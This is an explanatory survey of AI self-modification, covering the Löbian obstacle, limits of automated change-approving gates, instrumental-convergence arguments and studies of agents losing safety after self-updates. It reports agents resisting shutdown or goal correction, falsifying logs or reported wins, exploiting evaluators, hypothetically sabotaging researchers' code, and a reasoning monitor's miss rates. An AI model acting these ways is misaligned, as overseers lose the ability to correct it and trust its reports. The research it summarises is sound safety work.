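The obstacle to proving changes safe is weak evidence that self-modification is dangerous. An agent that must prove a change safe before making it will stay as it is when it cannot find a proof, so the immediate result is too little change. Agents that don't modify themselves face the same problem. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that keeps its code unchanged is choosing a successor identical to itself, and it has just as much difficulty justifying its own future reasoning.

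### Proposed ways round the obstacle

Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is that a button eventually gets pressed. The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. But the agent is in the same position at every later step, so it never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC avoids this because it cannot justify relying on its future self, so it presses the button. A good solution has to permit safe changes without permitting endless delay.

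One approach requires the parent to trust its successor only about a restricted class of statements. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories, all of which prove only true statements, in which each theory can show that the next is reliable about statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a program can check each case ψ(ℓ). An example is "up to time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world", for a world that a computer could simulate. Because the sequence is infinite, the number of permitted rewrites has no limit. The statement "someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, because it is about some time rather than every time. Fallenstein and Soares show that the method can handle a total of future rewards if later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate the quantities. They still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

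Another approach restricts the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting it think but not act. The parent then has to decide only whether to accept particular conclusions, which is an easier problem. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some parts of the code are off limits. One reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on these problems, asks whether it would be enough to fix the top level of the learning algorithm and let the AI underneath become very capable. This would avoid some of the difficulty, but the fixed part could never improve, and everything would depend on its designers having got it right.

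**Probabilistic reflection.** In 2013, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász tried using probabilities in place of proofs. Alfred Tarski had shown in 1936 that a formal language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, because one could then construct a version of "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the new result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities, and satisfies this rule for all fractions a and b:

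    If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr( a < Pr(φ) < b ) = 1

If the system's probability for φ lies between two numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact, however close the numbers are. It need not assign probability 1 to the exact value, and this small imprecision avoids the contradiction. The result shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute it. Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form.

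*Logical Induction* (2016) gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them with more computation. A computer can carry it out, but far too slowly for practical use. The method treats probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays out if the statement is true. The central requirement is roughly that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. A reasoner that meets this requirement learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

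The reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), this trust has only limited precision, as in the earlier probabilistic result. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, then on that supposition it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% now.

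That comes close to what a parent needs from a successor, but the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no stated length. They concern beliefs, so they don't show that the reasoner will act well. They also concern a reasoner's trust in its own later self, while a successor may have a completely different design. *Abram Demski*, a description of one mentor's project from the research-training programme MATS, sets out work on when one reasoner should trust another. The first represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the second represents progress by AI.

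A parent system usually can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do. Researchers call reasoning under this limitation Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to think its moves would tend towards winning. In formal work, the parent likewise proves things about every action the successor might take, without listing each action. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how to make such reasoning reliable.

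Reflective oracles, a related mathematical tool, allow agents to form consistent beliefs about themselves and about similar agents. *Seeking Collaborators* points out that they do this by assuming a kind of computation that can predict the output of any computation, including its own. This assumption removes the hard part of the problem, which is deciding whether to trust a successor whose actions the agent cannot fully foresee.

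Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that know only true things and never believe contradictions, but don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem does not follow in this logic, so the obstacle disappears. The logic may be a realistic model of how people think, but it is less helpful for a program that approves changes by proof in ordinary mathematics, where Löb's theorem still applies.

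### Limits on automated tests and reviewers

Most present systems don't use proofs, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar limit applies to any fully automatic gate, meaning a program that accepts or rejects proposed changes. The gate could be a set of tests or another AI model that reviews the changes.

They call a gate sound if every change that it accepts is a real improvement, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. No gate that always reaches a decision can be both for all possible programs. To see why, suppose that V is such a gate, and that success means stopping and printing 1. The current program p prints 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that has access to its own code and does the following:

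1. It runs V to find out whether V would accept q as a replacement for p.
2. If V would accept q, it prints 0. If V would reject q, it prints 1.

If V accepts q, then q is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q is an improvement, so V is not complete.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, but their construction adds a concrete example of a program that exploits its evaluator. They also show that no gate can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. This task is easier than judging every proposal. It remains impossible in general even if the gate can make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to find a case where the gate fails, but such a case still exists.

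A gate can easily be sound alone by rejecting every change, or complete alone by accepting every change. A gate that requires a proof can be sound, as the Gödel machine is supposed to be, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements.

The result does not apply to gates that consult a person, because a person's decision isn't the output of a fixed program. People make mistakes too, and the result leaves open whether they can do better. The result also does not apply if the gate measures only what a program does within a fixed time and considers a limited number of proposals, because the gate can then run every proposal for that long. The program q no longer works in this case, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would run out of time.

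Practical systems mostly work within such limits. The danger then is that the gate measures the wrong thing. In an example from Moser and colleagues, here with ten tasks, the first program can solve all ten but is too slow to finish any within the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, all approved by the gate, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5.

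This example involves no self-reference, and nothing in it tries to deceive the gate. Human engineers who relied on the same test could make the same five mistakes. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

Two other recent papers apply such limits to AI more directly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with limited resources cannot certify from within that it, or its successor, is generally capable, because general capability depends on tasks it has never seen. The agent can still improve on the tasks it has. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle constrain recursive self-improvement but do not rule it out. It argues that self-improving systems lack an accurate model of how they process information, make errors and respond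 to changes. Such a model could help a system predict the effects of an update, but both limits apply however well a system understands itself.

### What proofs can still do

An outside checker avoids the Löbian obstacle because the system doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that a self-modifying program should accept a change only if it comes with a proof, and a small, independent program has checked that proof. A language model can propose both the change and the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

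Amin's working example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. This one can also change its own rules. A change may give meaning to expressions that had none, but it must not alter the result of any expression that already worked. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists for it. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only if the change passes a gate one level up.

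People still have to trust the checker and its logic. This is much easier than trusting a whole AI system, because the checker is small and stays the same when the system changes. But a proof guarantees only the property someone wrote down. Amin's property protects existing behaviour, and a new feature could satisfy it and still be harmful.

Some critics think proof has received too much attention. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that any proof about an agent's environment rests on assumed probabilities, such as how likely the agent's observations and memories are to be correct, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a good objection to proofs about the physical world but a weaker one to proofs about code. Fallenstein and Soares defend formal logic mainly as a way to reason about the code of a system's future versions.

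Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, argues that MIRI focuses too much on the Löbian obstacle. Proofs can fail for more ordinary reasons, such as mistakes in the formal description, bugs in the checker and errors by the people who use it. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996 after verification had given false assurance. In his view, the obstacle is just one more reason proofs are never completely reliable, and the practical aim is to make disaster less likely. The criticism is fair for engineering, but it doesn't answer the theoretical question of how one reasoner can justify relying on another.

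Developers of present AI models use tests and estimates instead of proofs of safety. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody knows how to write "safe" as a formula about them, or how to give accurate axioms for the people and computers that the model will deal with. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, presents its system as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. Its co-authors include Schmidhuber, who proposed the original, proof-based Gödel machine.

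Bukatin recommends making changes gradually, so that each version differs only slightly from the last. An operator could run a new component slowly at first, or install it in only a few copies of the system and leave some older copies unchanged. This gives the operator time to notice a fault and limits the damage in the meantime. Unlike a proof, a test requires running the new version. Bukatin warns that if that version is much more capable than anything before it and has harmful properties, it may be too late to prevent harm once it is running.

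## Whether a system would want to change itself

Here, a system "wants" something if it acts as if it preferred some outcomes to others, whether or not it has feelings. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its scaffold because its designers built it to. Some theorists expect that a capable system with a goal would try to improve itself even if nobody asked, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability. If they are right, self-modification is dangerous partly because of what such a system would do with it.

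### The intelligence explosion and the basic drives

Good's article on the intelligence explosion, published in 1965 or 1966 depending on the source, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

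The machine doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined people teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied a motive. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The part of his argument that concerns self-modification runs roughly as follows:

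1. The system has a goal and takes the actions that it expects to serve the goal best.
2. More ability helps with most goals. An improvement to the system's own software lasts, so it helps with everything the system does afterwards.
3. The system is more likely to achieve most goals if its later versions still pursue them.
4. The system can change itself and can predict roughly what a change will do.
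5. Therefore, unless something counteracts these tendencies, it will try to improve itself and to protect its goal from change.

The two tendencies can conflict, because a change that increases a system's ability might accidentally alter its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro therefore predicts that a system will study itself carefully and state its goal explicitly before changing itself. He expects it to express the goal as a utility function and to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve.

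His example is a chess-playing robot, which he chose because the goal sounds harmless. Switching the robot off would stop it from winning more games, so by its own standard it should resist. The argument requires a goal that people would regret seeing a much more capable system pursue, but the goal doesn't have to be hostile.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system for setting its stored utility function to zero. A system short of storage might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception comes from game theory, where a system might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and show this change to an opponent to make its threats credible.

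The general idea is now known as instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the idea is appealing because it would let us predict some of the goals an agent would adopt as means, even if we knew nothing about its final goals, the things it values for their own sake.

### An agent offered an easier goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would in fact keep its goal. Their agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action in the world and also chooses either the policy (the rule that picks its actions) or the utility function that it will have from then on. Each step is worth between 0 and 1. The agent values later steps less, multiplying the value of a step that is k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.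 The most it can get in total is

    1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

They define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future step by the utility function that it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent judges the future by its current utility function, and assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that a changed version of itself will act differently.

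One example is an agent that plays chess by submitting its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board.

A made-up example shows what each agent would do. Let γ be 0.9, so that the maximum total is 10, and let each game be one step, worth 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. An agent that tries to win does so in 60% of its games, while one that has accepted the new utility function has no reason to play well and wins 10%.

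| Agent | Value it expects if it refuses | Value it expects if it accepts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so it may accept |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

Any agent that accepts will score 1 by the original goal. The hedonistic agent expects 10 because it scores its future with the new function. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep playing as well as before.

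Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal choice. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep collecting this easy reward, and could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent might damage itself without recognizing that it had anything to lose. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will serve its original goal equally well. It may still accept harmless changes, such as faster code.

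An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also concludes that an agent will not choose to change its utility function. The proof assumes that an agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption.

The theorem about realistic agents applies only to changes to the utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reported false wins. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that removed the markers from its logs similarly corrupted the evidence without changing the goal.

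The realistic design best prevents an agent from corrupting its own goal, but it also has a serious drawback. If the designers got the utility function wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the correction is a loss by its current utility function. For the same reason, an agent that is supposed to learn its goals gradually may modify itself so that it stops learning.

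Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal is never failing to pursue a goal it still has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic considers Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal then and is giving up a necessary means to it. One of the paper's authors replies that Marian can foresee the unpainted wall and still regard it as irrelevant, because by then she will no longer want it blue.

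The critic is right about an agent that cares whether the wall ends up blue, but an intelligent agent could instead care only about satisfying whatever goal it has at each moment. Another participant still expects developers to build agents that protect their present goals, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful agents that are different. This prediction about what developers will build is narrower than Omohundro's claim, which covers advanced systems of any design.

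### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops this assumption. Its agent can make slightly worse choices, as long as the total discounted value it expects is within a small ε of the best possible.

The trouble comes from discounting. From the first step, a loss of δ at step t looks like a loss of only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ. The agent may accept any change whose loss looks no larger than ε, so the actual loss at step t can be as large as

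    ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 again and ε at 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum, the possible loss exceeds 1 at step 23 and reaches the full 10 at step 45. In the chess example, the agent might accept a change that has no effect for 44 games and then makes it lose every game. A test of its first 40 games would find nothing wrong. If the agent could not modify itself, the possible loss would stay at ε at every step.

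Other imperfections do not grow in this way. Suppose an agent always chooses the best action by its own standard, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. However long it runs, the value it can expect to lose from any point onwards is at most

    2ε / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step causes a total loss of at most 0.2. The original error does not compound because the agent never adopts a change that looks worse by its own standard. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits on the loss for agents that have slightly wrong beliefs about their environment or are too impatient.

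These are worst cases, for an agent that can make any change at any time and has nobody to correct it. Real agents might decline much more slowly or not at all. The result shows that a small error in an agent's choices can remove the guarantee, and that the agent can drift away from its goal without any motive.

### Salib's reply

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each change will do. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers an AI that lacks this knowledge. He accepts the usual reasons for people to fear a much more capable AI: it might have different goals, power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. He argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear its own successor.

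Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more capable AI and copies its goal into it. If the goal is "maximise the paper clips that I make", the "I" in the copy refers to the new AI, so the two AIs compete for metal. The first AI could avoid this by retraining itself instead, so that there is only ever one AI and one reward.

Salib argues that retraining is also risky because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that only correlated with the intended one during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for using keys to open chests in settings that always had more chests than keys. When they then put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

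In the same way, the paper-clip AI may have learned to value bending metal. After further training, its successor might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips and so score better in training, but it would be a failure by the original AI's values. The original could not simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights, where neither people nor the AI can read it.

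Good briefly raised a similar possibility in 1962, writing that a "selfish" machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Salib argues that a machine that improves itself has the same problem if its goals might change. The Löbian obstacle gives an agent that relies on proof a comparable reason to avoid modifying itself.

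Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning its successor. An AI that can improve itself before it recognises the risk will continue until it does. One that can already align its successors has no reason to stop. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk, then improving, then aligning, because each ability appears to require the ones before it and more. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

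This would give people time to solve alignment first, but an AI's reluctance to improve itself could also make it dangerous. Salib suggests that such AIs might also stop people from building better models, by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. They would have an extra reason to do so, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

### Objections to Salib

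Critics have pointed out that an AI that has solved its own alignment problem may only have found a way to pass on a goal that is bad for people. A simple goal such as maximising paper clips may also be easier to specify and check than one that respects everything people care about. If so, a badly aligned system could improve itself sooner than a well-aligned one, which would have more to lose from a small error. This objection is good if AIs can write down their goals, but weaker if the goals are hidden in the weights, because then even a simple goal is hard to find and transfer.

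Many improvements also carry little risk to an AI's goals. It could use faster hardware, write better tools or run temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib discusses hardware and copies, and replies that building faster hardware would take a lot of visible real-world activity, that a large increase in speed might change a system's priorities, and that large groups often act against the goals of their members. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that an AI would refuse every such change. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any change to its weights, so any goals implicit in them stayed the same. Salib's argument applies better to SEAL, which retrains the model.

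An AI might also recognise the risk that its successor won't share its goal, and take it anyway. If it expects people to replace it soon with a model that has quite different goals, it would do better to create a successor with even a one in ten chance of sharing its own. Competition between AIs would give it a similar reason to take the risk. People face the same choice, and Salib acknowledges that companies keep building more capable AI despite the dangers, partly because they expect their rivals to do so.

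His account of the three abilities also assumes that self-improvement requires understanding. He recognises that external selection could improve a system unaware of its goals, but expects this to be less reliable than deliberate research. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines selection with deliberate research, and neither the agent nor the program that tests its changes has to check whether the successor will share the agent's goals.

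Finally, Salib warns that people may order the improvement regardless of what the AI wants. Claude already helps build its successors because Anthropic asks it to, and progress at the company has not levelled off. This does not refute his prediction, which depended on AIs having a say. But Salib found that GPT-4 could explain the risk in 2024, which suggests that being able to explain it is not enough to make a model refuse to help.

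### From motive to action

Omohundro's argument establishes that self-improvement would be useful to many agents, but not that they would pursue it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the same step from usefulness to pursuit in the parallel argument about self-preservation. Surviving may help with almost any single goal, but an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people prefer, and some of these could conflict with surviving. Self-improvement could also conflict with an agent's other goals, since an agent that values people's consent would act against that value by changing itself without permission.

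The strength of the motive also matters. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to test whether agents with randomly chosen desires would favour the same means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports his finding that they may tend to keep their options open, but notes that people do this too, and that valuing options is very different from causing a catastrophe to preserve them. How far an agent would go depends on its goals and what it counts as satisfying them. A chess agent that wants to win its next game has much less use for a more capable successor than one that wants to win as many games as possible for ever.

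These arguments also don't settle what a particular system will do, even if it has a motive to change itself. An agent that expects to keep running has less reason to gamble on an uncertain successor than one that expects to be replaced soon, and its operators can influence that expectation. Operators also decide what the agent can change. An agent that can edit only its own notes would first have to obtain more access to retrain its weights, however useful retraining would be.

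## What happens to safety when agents update themselves

An agent that updates itself can become less safe even if it has none of the motives that Omohundro described. A habit it picks up from ordinary work may cause harm in a different situation. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for this effect by comparing how agents respond to harmful or delicate requests before and after they update themselves.

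### The misevolution study

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested updates to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. The workflow is the sequence of steps an agent follows, and is part of its scaffold. They call self-modification "misevolution" when it leads to harmful results nobody intended.

Their first tests used models that had trained themselves. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from trying to solve them. In another, AgentGen, a model generates environments and planning tasks to train an agent. After this training, every model was less safe on standard tests, even though its practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers ran Absolute-Zero on two models for 200 steps and tested their safety every 10 steps, it fell gradually. A third system, SEAgent, learns to use a computer by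 practising tasks based on its recent failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but followed the instructions and clicked on the websites afterwards.

A coding agent became less safe through memory alone. It worked through SWE-bench problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned, while its weights stayed fixed. Afterwards, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports a similar gap in fine-tuned models, which often gave safe answers without refusing.

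A second memory experiment used 40 short cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose unsafe actions in more than 60% of the cases. Without the records, none of the seven models chose an unsafe action, which is good evidence that the records caused the behaviour. The result shows how strongly a misleading memory can influence a model, but because the researchers wrote the records, it doesn't show how often an agent would acquire such a memory.

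In a more realistic version, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated rounds. It behaved well until round 60, then abruptly got worse. Shortly before that, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it came to associate refunds with high ratings. Lin and colleagues describe a related "tipping" process, in which small losses of alignment accumulate until they reach a threshold and the agent's behaviour collapses. The refund experiment tested one model on only ten requests at a time, so it can't show how common sudden changes are.

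To test how safely agents make and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second was similar but riskier, for example because the archive might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool had a flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. These figures cover only agents that could reuse their tools, so they don't show how often the same models would make the same mistakes when writing new code for each task.

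The agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular public software projects, and the most careful model refused only 7.28% of them. An agent that installs software but doesn't modify itself would face the same problem.

The last experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows. After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow, which looked innocuous, made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. For harmful requests, the combining step could favour the most detailed attempt, which was also the most harmful. The Darwin Gödel Machine arrived at much the same technique, and a human engineer could easily have chosen it too.

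Shao and colleagues tried simple fixes. They told the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, and they added a safety instruction to the step that combined the three attempts. Both helped, but neither restored the original level of safety:

| What changed | Measure | Before the update | After the update | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
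| Coding agent's memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory in the 40 cases | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling agents to assess outside software before accepting it worked best, raising one model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. Most of these fixes were only a sentence or two of instructions, so their limited success doesn't show that stronger checks would fail. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, scanning each new tool for flaws before the agent can store it.

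### Replications with closer controls

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated the memory experiment with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They left the models' weights unchanged and let the agents learn only from harmless tasks. The agents then carried out more harmful requests in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three tests). On a web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

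Prompt length alone can change how a model behaves, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where the agent kept learning as it worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests with its memories and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the content of the memories, which were records of successful work and so showed how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, although each memory was harmless. The researchers also read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In a minority of them, the memory had only fixed a formatting problem that had stopped the agent from finishing. These agents became more competent without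 becoming less cautious, but a test that counts completed harmful tasks can't distinguish greater competence from reduced caution.

Adding memories of refusals largely prevented the decline, but the agents then did worse on harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-updating agents with copies that could not update. The agents acted as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. They worked first on everyday tasks that rewarded speed or thoroughness, then on new tasks where the same habits might be unsafe. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to.

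The self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the fixed copies failed none. This looks decisive, but the researchers had searched for tests that the fixed copy would pass and the self-updating agent would fail. A fairer comparison includes every test that they tried during the search:

| | Self-updating agents | Fixed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety failures in selected tests | 316 of 720 (43.9%) | 0 of 720 |
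| Safety failures in all tests tried | 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) | 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) |
| Selected tasks completed | 47.2% | 35.7% |

A difference of eight percentage points is still substantial, but it may be somewhat overestimated because the search kept revising tests to find this kind of failure.

Das and colleagues then built a monitor that read one model's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memories, but only 54.8% of those that came from tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code of a tool it wrote earlier.

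*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how a similar fault can arise when some practice tasks are malicious. An agent might learn an unsafe way to do a job labelled "monitoring", save it as a skill, and reuse it when someone asks for ordinary monitoring. The paper pairs each malicious task with a similar harmless one to test whether the agent's skill preserves the distinction.

### Updates that preserved or improved safety

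Self-modification can also make an agent safer, particularly if safety is part of what it learns from. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that uses evidence from completed tasks to make small changes to an agent's safety instructions and skills. People can inspect and reverse these changes. The system also trains the model to use the updated instructions and skills, and achieved a better balance of safety and usefulness than existing methods.

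In *ANCHOR* (2026), the agent still learns from ordinary tasks, but a separate language model inspects the process at several points and gives feedback. This reduced the loss of safety and largely preserved the agent's abilities. Lin and colleagues call the erosion of alignment a "structural consequence" of unconstrained self-evolution. The *ANCHOR* results are compatible with that claim, but they suggest that constraints can reduce the erosion.

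Checks can also reject good updates. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut harmful updates (those that made the agent perform worse) from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from 0% to 16.5%. The safeguards made the system more cautious but no better at judging updates, since the check's verdict agreed with the agent's performance on new tasks only about 56% of the time with or without them.

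The effect on safety also depends on the training method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. On average, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3.

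Their explanation treats each answer as following one of several possible paths. Let g be the chance that a path leads to a correct answer and s the chance that it is safe. Training multiplies the probability of each path by w = e^(g/β), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. The change in average safety is then at most

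    |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where Cov measures how far safety and w vary together, and E[w] is the average of w. If success on the task has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. The customer-service agent was in the opposite position, because giving away refunds improved its ratings.

The experiments support this only in part. The fine-tuned models learned from different data than the others, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Results also varied around the average. On the largest of the five safety tests, reinforcement learning raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 9.9% to 15.7%. Fine-tuning raised the same model's rate to 27.5% with one data set and 50.3% with another.

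### SAHOO and the measurement of drift

If safety declines gradually, an operator could measure the change and stop before it goes too far. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a system that does this. A model attempts a task, receives feedback and revises its answer for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the system compares the new answer with the first one and calculates a Goal Drift Index (GDI):

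    GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The four terms measure changes in meaning, in the overall pattern of recent answers, in format and length, and in vocabulary. The researchers set the weights using a small set of answers that people had labelled for drift. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44. Made-up scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 would give an index of about 0.47 and stop the process. The process also stops if an answer breaks all of its constraints, if the model is too likely to lose its earlier gains, or if quality has barely changed for three cycles.

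The index measures how much an answer has changed, not how harmful it is. Correcting a badly wrong answer could produce a high score, while adding one dangerous sentence to a long answer might hardly affect the score.

Sahoo and colleagues ran the system on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Quality scores rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness, and average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. The model broke no constraints in programming or mathematics, but it broke 170 in the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them by making things up.

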